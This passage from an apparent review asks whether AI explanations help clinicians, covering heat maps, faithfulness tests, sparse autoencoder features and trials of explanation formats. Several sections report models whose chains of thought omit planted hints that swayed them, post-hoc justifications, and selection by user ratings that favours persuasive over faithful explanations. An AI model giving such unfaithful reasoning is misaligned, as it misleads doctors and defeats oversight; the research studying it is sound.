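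These formats differed in how firmly the AI told physicians what to do, and none was an explanation in the ordinary sense. The results still cast doubt on a common assumption behind explanations, that doctors reason better when they have more material to reason with.

### Showing where the AI tends to fail

In the 272-person experiment that found no benefit from stating the AI's overall accuracy, participants did make better decisions when they learned how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one. According to *Beyond Confidence Scores*, this information was especially helpful when the AI was confident but wrong, which is where a confidence score fails. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so the information seems to have improved their decisions without explaining the AI to them.

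The participants predicted people's incomes, not diagnoses. According to *Behzad et al. 2025*, a set of notes on the original research paper, the researchers produced the information by training a decision tree on the main AI's mistakes. A decision tree is a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and this one could identify and describe the kinds of case in which the AI was likely to err. *Behzad et al. 2025* also reports that any information about performance improved results to some degree, which conflicts with the statement that overall accuracy made no difference. The two accounts agree that information about similar cases helped.

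For the emergency doctor with the breathless patient, such a display might show that the software was right in 58% of earlier patients with a shadow at the base of the lung and a history of heart failure. The doctor could use that figure without judging the software's reasons. But the figure is imprecise when the record is small. If the hospital had only 30 similar patients, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 75%. The display would also be slow to reflect a new fault. If the hospital replaced its X-ray machines and the software began to misread the images, the display would keep showing the old success rate until staff had recorded enough errors.

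### Training

Training could address several causes at once by teaching clinicians that wrong answers can come with fluent reasons and that citations need careful reading. General training may not be enough, since flawed advice still misled physicians in the trial in Pakistan after a 20-hour course. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial couldn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Twenty hours each is also a lot of time for a hospital to require of several hundred doctors without knowing the benefit.

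Shorter instruction may change little. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with clinicians, patients, students and other staff. Participants rated how much transparency they would need before accepting various uses of AI, then heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on black-box models, the main explanation methods and the limits of each. Their requirements did not shift substantially afterwards. The panel was small and self-selected, and the workshops did not test whether participants could spot a wrong answer.

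A course could instead teach clinicians the known errors of the tool they use, with practice cases in which the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence. This would combine training with the record of similar cases. Researchers could test it by comparing how often trained and untrained clinicians keep a correct diagnosis when the tool suggests a wrong one.

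## Can readers tell a faithful explanation from a persuasive one?

An explanation of a diagnosis contains claims about both the patient and the software. If the software gives "the shadow has blurred edges" as its reason for diagnosing pneumonia, a doctor can check the X-ray for blurred edges. But the explanation is faithful only if the blurred edges led the software to its diagnosis, and the doctor can't tell that from the X-ray.

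An explanation's faithfulness therefore depends on the model it explains, while its persuasiveness depends on its reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly separates faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. The invented examples below all concern the breathless emergency patient whom the software has diagnosed with pneumonia.

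| Explanation | What drove the model | What the doctor sees | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and persuasive | The shadow in the lung | A heat map over the shadow | Accepts the diagnosis |
| Faithful but unpersuasive | Thin muscle around the shoulders | A heat map over the shoulders | Dismisses the diagnosis |
| Unfaithful but persuasive | The marker for a portable X-ray machine | A paragraph about the shadow and the patient's fever | Accepts the diagnosis |
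| Unfaithful and unpersuasive | The shadow in the lung | A heat map over an empty corner, because the heat-map method failed | Dismisses the diagnosis |

A faithful heat map could lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. Suppose the model looks at the shoulder muscles because it has learned that frail patients, who have less muscle, more often inhale food and develop pneumonia, and that this pattern holds in other hospitals too. The cue is then valid, but doctors don't look for pneumonia in the shoulders, so a heat map that highlights them could make the doctor distrust the model. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the heat maps that fell on bone in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues came from a deliberately biased model. A heat map can't show whether an unfamiliar cue is valid, so somebody has to test whether the cue still predicts the disease in new patients.

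### Scrambling the model and removing the evidence

A doctor can't see what drove the model, but a researcher who can run it repeatedly can change something and observe the effect. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple test of this kind for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They made a heat map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) with random ones. They did this layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and made a new map of the same image at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects what the trained network used should change.

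The map hardly changed with some popular methods, including guided backpropagation. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, which can look like a sensible outline of an object regardless of what the network is doing. Grad-CAM, the technique behind many medical heat maps, passed the test. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it marks the regions that most affected the model's output.

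A more direct test is to remove the evidence that the explanation identifies. If a heat map marks a shadow on an X-ray, a researcher can cover the shadow and run the model again. If the score for pneumonia barely falls, the shadow was not necessary for the model's prediction. The result can mislead, though, because a blank patch is unlike anything in an ordinary X-ray, and the patch itself may change the score.

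*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test to three commercial language models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, giving up to five reasoning steps per question and quoting the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then redacted one step's evidence at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. The researchers see this as a likely sign that the models often justified their answers after the fact.

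However, a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one clue is removed. One example question describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. A doctor who used all three signs might well give the same answer with only two. The test shows whether each piece of evidence was necessary, but a faithful explanation can include evidence that was used without being necessary.

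In the same paper, removing steps slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models. The paper also reports that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which would be strange if the steps mattered, but this compares the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers spoiled, and the models gave far fewer wrong answers. For ChatGPT-5, which got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, the published figures imply that removing steps corrected about 33% of the wrong answers (roughly 2.6) and spoiled about 5% of the right ones (roughly 4.6).

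Researchers can also damage the reasoning itself to see whether the answers change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) deleted steps or swapped decisive words in chains of thought, then had the models continue from the damaged versions. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models did just as well without any chain of thought, so they evidently didn't need their written reasoning for these medical questions. Most of the 14 models were small or old, and a stronger model might depend more on its reasoning on harder problems.

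The same team edited the questions to see whether the models' reasoning would change. When they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. The team made many such edits, changing the severity of an illness, a negation, or the patient's age or sex. Averaged over the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the chain of thought nor changed the answer.

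That figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A chain of thought can fairly omit a detail that makes no difference to the answer. The measure also favours erratic models. Meditron-7B had the best score, at 26%, but it answered only 24% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and it often changed its answer even when an edit didn't affect the clinical content.

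### Planting a hint

To learn whether a model leaves an influence out of its reasoning, a researcher can plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding cues, such as a suggested answer, to the questions they gave to language models. The cues swayed the answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version of the test on 12 models whose developers had released them for anyone to download. The procedure has four steps:

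1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option, since the hint almost certainly caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

When Chen and colleagues used this procedure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's 12 models averaged 69.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 had become more open about its reasons. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the score depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young scored the same cases in two ways:

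| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key contains this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

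When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models acknowledged it either about half the time or almost always, depending on how acknowledgment was measured. The keyword search counted any chain of thought that reported what the professor believed. The AI judge decided whether the model's reasoning depended on that opinion, which is closer to what a reader needs to know.

Doctors may never see the chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products often hide it, summarise it with a smaller model or show only a label such as "analysing". Someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its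 answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to medical questions, in the form of a line that named one option as correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the three models they tested chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The position of earlier correct answers had little effect on the models. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, they hardly ever chose B wrongly on the next question, although positional cues had swayed the older models that Turpin and colleagues tested.

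A model that relies on an answer suggested by the user, without disclosing it, could mislead a doctor. In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter that suggests pneumonia. If the model adopts that suggestion but its explanation cites only findings from the X-ray, the doctor may count the referring colleague's opinion twice, once in the letter and once in what looks like an independent reading of the image.

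### What readers do with bad explanations

These tests need repeated access to the model, which a doctor with one patient and one explanation doesn't have. The doctor can still judge whether the explanation makes medical sense. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how well that works in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

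Three radiologists had rated whether each explanation was medically correct, separately from whether the finding was correct. A written explanation can accurately describe a hazy area but attribute it to the wrong disease. The AI can also be right about the disease while citing signs that aren't there. The ratings did not measure faithfulness, since an explanation could describe the X-ray accurately even if the AI had based its finding on something else.

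When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with both text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. The text misled participants most when its medical content was relatively good, making them about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong finding than with no explanation. Some of these differences are no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

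The combined display gave the best results only when right advice came with a relatively accurate explanation or wrong advice came with a relatively inaccurate one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, and the gain remained significant after the correction. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, the combined display seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Hospitals can't ensure that wrong advice always comes with a less accurate explanation, although it did tend to.

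Heat maps probably helped because readers can sometimes see that one is wrong. Among participants who correctly rejected the AI's finding, the worse a heat map was, the more useful they rated it. Ratings of written explanations did not follow this pattern, perhaps because a wrong explanation can be as fluent as a correct one. However, the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, so an odd-looking heat map is not a reliable warning.

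Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested people with less knowledge to draw on. They gave 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical training, 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, a correct explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports these results from an early, unedited version of the paper:

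| Explanation | Correct answers | Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | Average confidence (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

The students became about equally confident with correct and misleading explanations. They were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but their confidence was about the same for both when the explanations were misleading.

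Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good, but the small benefit needs explaining. By these figures, students chose the promoted wrong option in about 64% of all their answers when they had a misleading explanation, compared with 20% when they had no explanation. If explanations can move students 44 points towards a wrong option, they should be able to move them more than two points towards a right one. The correct explanations may have argued less directly for a single option, in which case the difference comes from how the researchers wrote them. Gains and losses were more even among the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. One version of their paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

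An explanation can also mislead by omission. In a 2020 paper, *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people with legal training explanations of a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. Participants were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and listed only acceptable factors. These explanations gave the wrong reasons but still reproduced the model's decisions closely, because the factors they listed were correlated with race and gender.

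### How user approval could favour persuasive explanations

A developer could end up with persuasive but unfaithful explanations without intending to mislead anyone. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers choose explanations, or train models to write them, partly according to how users rate them.
2. Users give higher ratings to explanations that they find convincing.
3. Users can't see what drove the model, so a faithful explanation earns a higher rating only if it is also more convincing.

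If all three are true, repeated selection will make explanations more convincing but not necessarily more faithful. It will also remove faithful explanations that put users off. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in 100 patients and relies on the portable-machine marker in 20 of them. One version of the software reports this, and doctors give those 20 explanations 2 out of 5 and the other 80 an average of 4. Another version describes the lungs every time and averages 4. The first version averages 3.6, so a developer who follows the ratings will choose the second and discard the one that revealed the fault.

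There is good evidence that users prefer convincing explanations to useful ones. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below even no explanation, although written explanations had led them to accept more wrong findings. They also judged the AI with heat maps 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, when both were equally accurate. In the dermatology experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, according to HospiMedica, people often found reasons more convincing when they were vague or generic, which leaves less for a reader to find wrong.

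It is less clear how far ratings determine what developers build. Lack and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to strengthen patterns that count as good responses. But developers can also reward a model for correct answers, regardless of what users think of its explanations. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this kind of training made chains of thought only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. So user approval cannot be the only reason explanations are unfaithful.

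### What an expert can check

Doctors may be better than most users at telling a faithful explanation from a persuasive one, because they can compare it with the case. A radiologist should give a poor rating to a paragraph that describes fluid in a clear lung, however well it reads. If experts rate the explanations, developers have to make them at least medically accurate, which is harder for a wrong diagnosis than for a right one.

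Some evidence suggests that clinical expertise helps readers judge AI answers. Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to questions that patients had posted online. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. Columbia DBMI describes clinical expertise as a firewall against convincing but wrong reasons, though the physicians in that dermatology experiment had few correct answers to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Expertise doesn't prevent every error. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of them did so.

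Even a perfect check of an explanation's medical claims would not test whether the explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, observes that checklists "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". In the emergency department, every sentence about the shadow and the fever could be true even if the model responded only to the portable-machine marker. Checking those sentences more carefully would then make the doctor more confident in a model that had used neither finding.

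Even experiments designed to catch blind trust in explanations can fail to test whether readers recognise an unfaithful one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors received an AI's recommended insulin dose with a deliberately faulty explanation. The researchers shuffled the patient's features and their supposed contributions to the dose, and experts then made sure that no item resembled a rare but plausible clinical situation. A doctor could therefore detect the fault from medical knowledge alone. Testing whether doctors can recognise unfaithfulness would have required explanations that were medically sensible but false about the model. Doctors could recognise these only if they could also change the patient's data and see how the recommended dose responded.

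For a single patient, it may be enough for the doctor to check the explanation's medical claims against the X-ray. If the signs of pneumonia are there, the diagnosis is probably right whatever the model based it on, and if they are clearly absent, the doctor can reject it. The danger is greatest when the X-ray is ambiguous, because the doctor may treat the model's diagnosis as extra evidence about the lungs when it reflects only which machine took the picture. The hospital has a larger problem, because a model that depends on the marker may fail for many patients at once when the hospital buys new machines, and medically accurate explanations would not reveal that risk beforehand.

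Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. That seems too strong if a doctor uses the text as a list of findings to look for, since a reminder to check the base of the lung is useful even if the model didn't use that region. But the doctor would have to treat the text as a suggestion about the patient, and a display that labels it "reasoning" encourages doctors to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Finding out what the model used is a job for someone who can run the planted-hint and removal tests or examine the model's internal computation.

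## Have explanations of a model's internal workings been tested on clinicians?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see a mechanistic explanation and then measured what they decided. Researchers have built such explanations for models that read X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI scans, and patient records, but they have mostly used other AI models to check the results. The closest thing to a clinical test involved one radiologist.

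Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) built one for chest X-rays (*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*). Their method could turn the emergency patient's X-ray into a list of labelled features.

### From an X-ray to a list of features

An image model first turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, its internal activity. The model that Abdulaal and colleagues studied produces 768 numbers per image. Nobody can interpret them one at a time, because the model has to represent far more than 768 concepts and so spreads each concept over many numbers. A single number may rise when the X-ray shows a pacemaker, a curved spine or any of several other unrelated things.

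The sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train once the image model is finished. Its first half converts the 768 numbers into the strengths of 49,152 features. Its second half tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from those strengths. In the basic version, training minimises this quantity:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *hᵢ*

*x* is the original list of numbers, *x̂* is the rebuilt list and *hᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. The first term grows with the rebuilding error. The second grows with the total strength of the features, and *λ* sets how much that counts. The sum of the two terms is lowest when each image is rebuilt from a small number of features, and a typical X-ray activated about 14 of the 49,152.

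The features have no labels after training, so Abdulaal and colleagues took the X-rays that activated each feature most strongly, collected the radiologists' reports on them, and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the feature. If the reports all mention a pacemaker, the label will be something like "pacemaker". For a new X-ray, the software looks up the labels of the active features.

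This labelling step could hide a fault that a doctor needs to know about. Suppose one feature responds to the marker for a portable X-ray machine. Reports on the sicker patients who get portable X-rays often describe hazy lungs and may not mention the machine, so the language model might label the feature "hazy shadows in the lungs". The sparse autoencoder would have correctly isolated what the image model used, but the doctor would mistake it for a legitimate medical reason.

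### Switching a feature off

A label describes what a feature responds to, but the feature may have had no effect on the diagnosis. To test whether it did, a researcher sets the feature's strength to zero and runs the rest of the model again. In an invented version of the emergency case, three features are active. The model adds their contributions to a starting score of −1.0 and converts the total score *s* into a probability of pneumonia, 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*).

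| Active feature | Contribution to the score | Probability of pneumonia with this feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow at the base of the right lung | +1.0 | 55% |
| Enlarged heart | −0.6 | 86% |
| Marker for a portable X-ray machine | +1.8 | 35% |

With all three features on, the score is 1.2 and the probability of pneumonia is 77%. Switching off the shadow leaves pneumonia slightly more likely than not, while switching off the marker reverses the diagnosis. The model therefore relied more on the machine marker than on the lung shadow. In a real network, the later steps do more than add up the features' contributions, so the researcher has to rerun the model to learn the effect of switching one off.

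The rebuilt activity never quite matches the original, so the model's answer can shift even when no features are switched off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) cut this noise about 86-fold by keeping the original activity and subtracting only the contribution of the features they wanted to remove. Researchers also need to switch off randomly chosen features for comparison, since any damage to a network may change its answer.

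Switching features off can reveal influences that a heat map would not show. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Such a model might say that an X-ray shows no pneumothorax, then say that the same X-ray does show a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording the question had changed MedGemma's answer, and found a feature that responded to how the question was framed.

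Removing that feature's contribution recovered an average of 45% of the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and fully reversed 15% of the changed answers. Most of the changed answers therefore had other causes as well. But when the researchers held the feature's strength fixed during ordinary use, the rate of changed answers fell by 31%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. A developer could make that repair without showing doctors the explanation.

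### Models that researchers have taken apart

Abdulaal and colleagues then produced whole radiology reports by giving Claude the labels of an X-ray's active features to combine into a report. On a standard measure of how well reports identify 14 kinds of finding, the system scored 34.3. Among existing models, CheXagent scored 22.5 and MAIRA-2, the best, scored 41.6. When the researchers added or removed the pacemaker feature and had an image generator redraw the X-ray, a pacemaker appeared or disappeared.

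The specialist radiologist mentioned above reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports written by this system, by CheXagent and by a simple baseline. The feature-based reports needed 7% fewer edits than the others and had almost half their rate of significant clinical errors. The radiologist graded the quality of the text and did not use it to diagnose or treat anyone. With so few reports and a single reader, the result is encouraging at most.

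Abdulaal and colleagues describe their system as verifiably faithful to the image model. That claim is fair for the features, because a researcher can check which ones were active and what happens without them, but it is too strong for the finished report, which also depends on labels that a language model inferred from other patients' reports.

Results were more mixed for MAIRA-2 itself, which Microsoft built to write the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, rewrote the activity of its middle layer as 16,384 features. GPT-4o labelled nearly every feature from text examples alone, because the researchers doubted it could read X-rays reliably. A language model then used each label to predict whether its feature would be active in new examples.

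The score for these predictions runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5. Some of the best labels were about chest tubes, and one described the use of the word "however" to introduce a possible problem. Many of the poor labels were too general to be useful, and 17 features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings."

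Bouzid and colleagues also strengthened individual features to see whether the reports changed as the labels predicted. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way without other changes. Strengthening a feature labelled as immediate notification by telephone added a false finding of a collapsed lung to one patient's report. Some failures are harmless, since a report that already mentions fluid around the lungs doesn't need to repeat it. But the false finding suggests that the label was wrong, the feature mixed several concepts, or the method of strengthening it was too crude. Language models wrote the labels and judged the reports, so the published scores don't show how a radiologist would have judged either.

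*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examined a model that looks for masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer) on mammograms. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the finding than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Keeping as few as ten of the 16,384 features nearly restored the original AUC in several tests, and switching off more than the top ten made it fall sharply.

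For calcifications, seven of the top ten features were strongly active inside the region marked in the dataset. Nakka reports weaker alignment for masses, but in the better-trained model the paper's average location score is higher for masses (about 0.17) than for calcifications (about 0.11). The comparison used existing marks on the images, and no clinician tried to use the features.

Mammo-SAE also found a possible confounding cue, something that affects the model's answer without being a sign of the disease. One feature responded to the image background and stayed active whether or not there was a calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant areas. The finding is worth following up, but a feature that is equally active in both cases does little to help the model tell them apart. Nakka also switched features off in groups, so this one would have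 to be removed alone to show whether it affected any diagnosis.

Later papers applied automatic labelling to other models. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used MedGemma to name features from another chest X-ray model and found the features easier to interpret than the model's raw activity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) covers 909,873 CT and MRI images and reports that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of performance on anatomical classification.

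The 87.8% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the original model's 0.907. The ten features reached an AUC of about 0.80, so they kept about 73% of the original model's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for so few features.

Wesp and colleagues tested feature labels by having MedGemma pick the correct label from five. It was right for 70 of the 100 clearest features in a medical image model and 83 of the 100 clearest in a general-purpose one, compared with 20 expected by chance. MedGemma had also written the labels, so its consistent mistakes could pass the test. The images showed normal anatomy and excluded disease. The researchers call expert evaluation a key next step.

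### When the features change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If it finds the concepts a model really uses, a second run from different random numbers should find roughly the same ones. Sainsbury and colleagues checked this on a small model that predicts events in patient records. They trained the sparse autoencoder three times, and only 21% of features closely matched across all the runs.

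Suppose a hospital retrains the sparse autoencoder used to explain its X-ray software's diagnoses. The explanation for the breathless patient changes from "shadow at the base of the right lung" to "raised diaphragm", even though the X-ray, the diagnosis and the model that made the diagnosis are the same. A doctor who had written the first explanation in the patient's notes would have recorded a reason that depended on how the autoencoder happened to be trained.

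If an explanation lists five features and each has a 21% chance of recurring after retraining, on average only about one will recur, and in about 31% of cases (0.79⁵) none will. This assumes that the features shown to doctors are no more stable than the rest, which nobody seems to have tested.

Two different sets of features might both describe the activity correctly, just as postcodes and school districts both divide up a city. That is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders as a research tool, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. If a hospital always used the same sparse autoencoder, the reasons would stop changing, but that wouldn't make them right. Showing only features that recur over several runs would be better, though it would leave much of the model unexplained. Larger models may also do somewhat better, since Sainsbury and colleagues cite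 a figure of 30% for large language models.

The features also lost information. Sainsbury and colleagues used them to predict which patients would die and compared the results with predictions from the model's raw activity and from a count of the events in each patient's record.

| Records used | AUC from features | AUC from raw activity | AUC from a simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours of intensive care, 208 hospitals (eICU-CRD) | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
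| First 48 hours of intensive care, one hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| One year of outpatient records | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The outpatient figures depend on only 41 deaths. In the single-hospital data, however, the features did clearly worse than the raw activity, and worse even than a count of events. They had looked better when the researchers used complete records, with an AUC of 0.997 against 0.975. But complete records include events such as orders for comfort care, which largely reveal that the patient is about to die. A doctor deciding on the second day doesn't have that information.

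If software predicts from the raw activity but uses features to explain its predictions, the explanations leave out part of what made the predictions accurate. If it predicts from the features instead, the explanations match what the predictions are based on, but the software makes more errors.

Switching features off did not clearly show that they mattered either. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off features linked to high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, to see whether the model would stop associating the blood thinner warfarin with a rising INR. Only two of four experiments had an effect that was in the expected direction and larger than the average effect of switching off random features. In all four, the effect was within the range of the random results.

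### What physicians say they want

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report, described a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result.

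The report's summary does not define "mechanistic". In a diagnostic scenario, the word could easily refer to a biomedical mechanism, such as how a failing heart causes fluid to collect in the lungs. Software can give that explanation without anyone examining the model's computation, so the finding can't support sparse autoencoders. Even if it did concern a model's internal workings, it would only show what physicians prefer, not what they would decide.

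*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% considered it important for AI to explain its diagnosis. They gave the best ratings to a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. But half of them trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested.

### Would features work better than heat maps?

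There is good reason to hope that features would help clinicians more than heat maps do, because a heat map marks a place, while a feature can name what the model detected there. Suppose software diagnoses a collapsed lung because it has recognised the tube that doctors use to treat one. A red patch over the chest would look sensible, but from the label "chest tube" a doctor could see that the software had detected the treatment and perhaps not the disease. Chest tubes are also among the things that MAIRA-2's features captured best. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps that fell on bone gave clinicians little protection, but the clinicians might have found the words "low bone density" harder to overlook as the model's reason for diagnosing pneumonia.

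Features can also connect a model to known physiology. Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, examined a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Its features correlated with how much the sound changes from moment to moment, and it tends to change less in people with the disease. This measure was related to the size of the putamen, a brain region involved in movement. A neurologist would find this easier to assess than a highlighted stretch of audio. But the acoustic measures did not predict the disease well by themselves, so the part of the model that people could understand did not fully explain its success.

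The main reason for doubt is that doctors read a feature as a description in words, and written reasons misled people more than heat maps did in several of the experiments described earlier. A label such as "shadow at the base of the right lung" may be just as persuasive as a sentence from a chatbot, and perhaps more so if doctors know it came from inside the model.

Doctors would also see only some of the active features. The MAIRA-2 sparse autoencoder had an average of 256 features active at a time. If well-labelled features are active as often as the others, only four or five of the 256 would have a label that scored above 0.75. Software that displayed only those would give a clear explanation even when a feature it left out had determined the model's output.

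The problem would remain if physicians wrote the labels, because they could disagree. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) imagine a feature that responds to chest pain, troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and a part of the electrocardiogram. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Doctors distinguish these diagnoses partly by whether troponin is raised. Metzger and colleagues suggest that several physicians label each feature and that developers record any disagreements.

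They also propose showing features to clinicians in the electronic health record, as a flowchart or in ordinary language. But they describe sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after training, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. The auditing role fits the evidence better, because a doctor on a ward can't switch features off.

Clinicians may not want a list of active features. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in how to use and act on the output, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance. Eight clinicians are too few to represent the profession, but a doctor treating a breathless patient has an obvious reason to ask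 what to do next before asking which features were active.

A trial could test these expectations by showing all clinicians the same AI diagnoses and randomly assigning each clinician to one of four groups. The first group would see only the diagnoses. The second would also see a heat map, and the third would instead see labels for the features that changed the diagnosis most when researchers switched them off. The fourth would see labels from a different patient with the same diagnosis. If clinicians followed the AI equally often with the real labels and those from another patient, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

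The trial would need to include many wrong AI diagnoses, because without added errors each group could have to make thousands of decisions. Some of the errors should come from a cue such as the portable-machine marker, and the explanation should show a correctly labelled feature that reveals the cue. If clinicians can use mechanistic explanations, those who see them would reject the diagnoses based on the cue more often than those who see only a heat map, and would still accept the correct ones.

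## Does looking inside a model help auditors find its faults?

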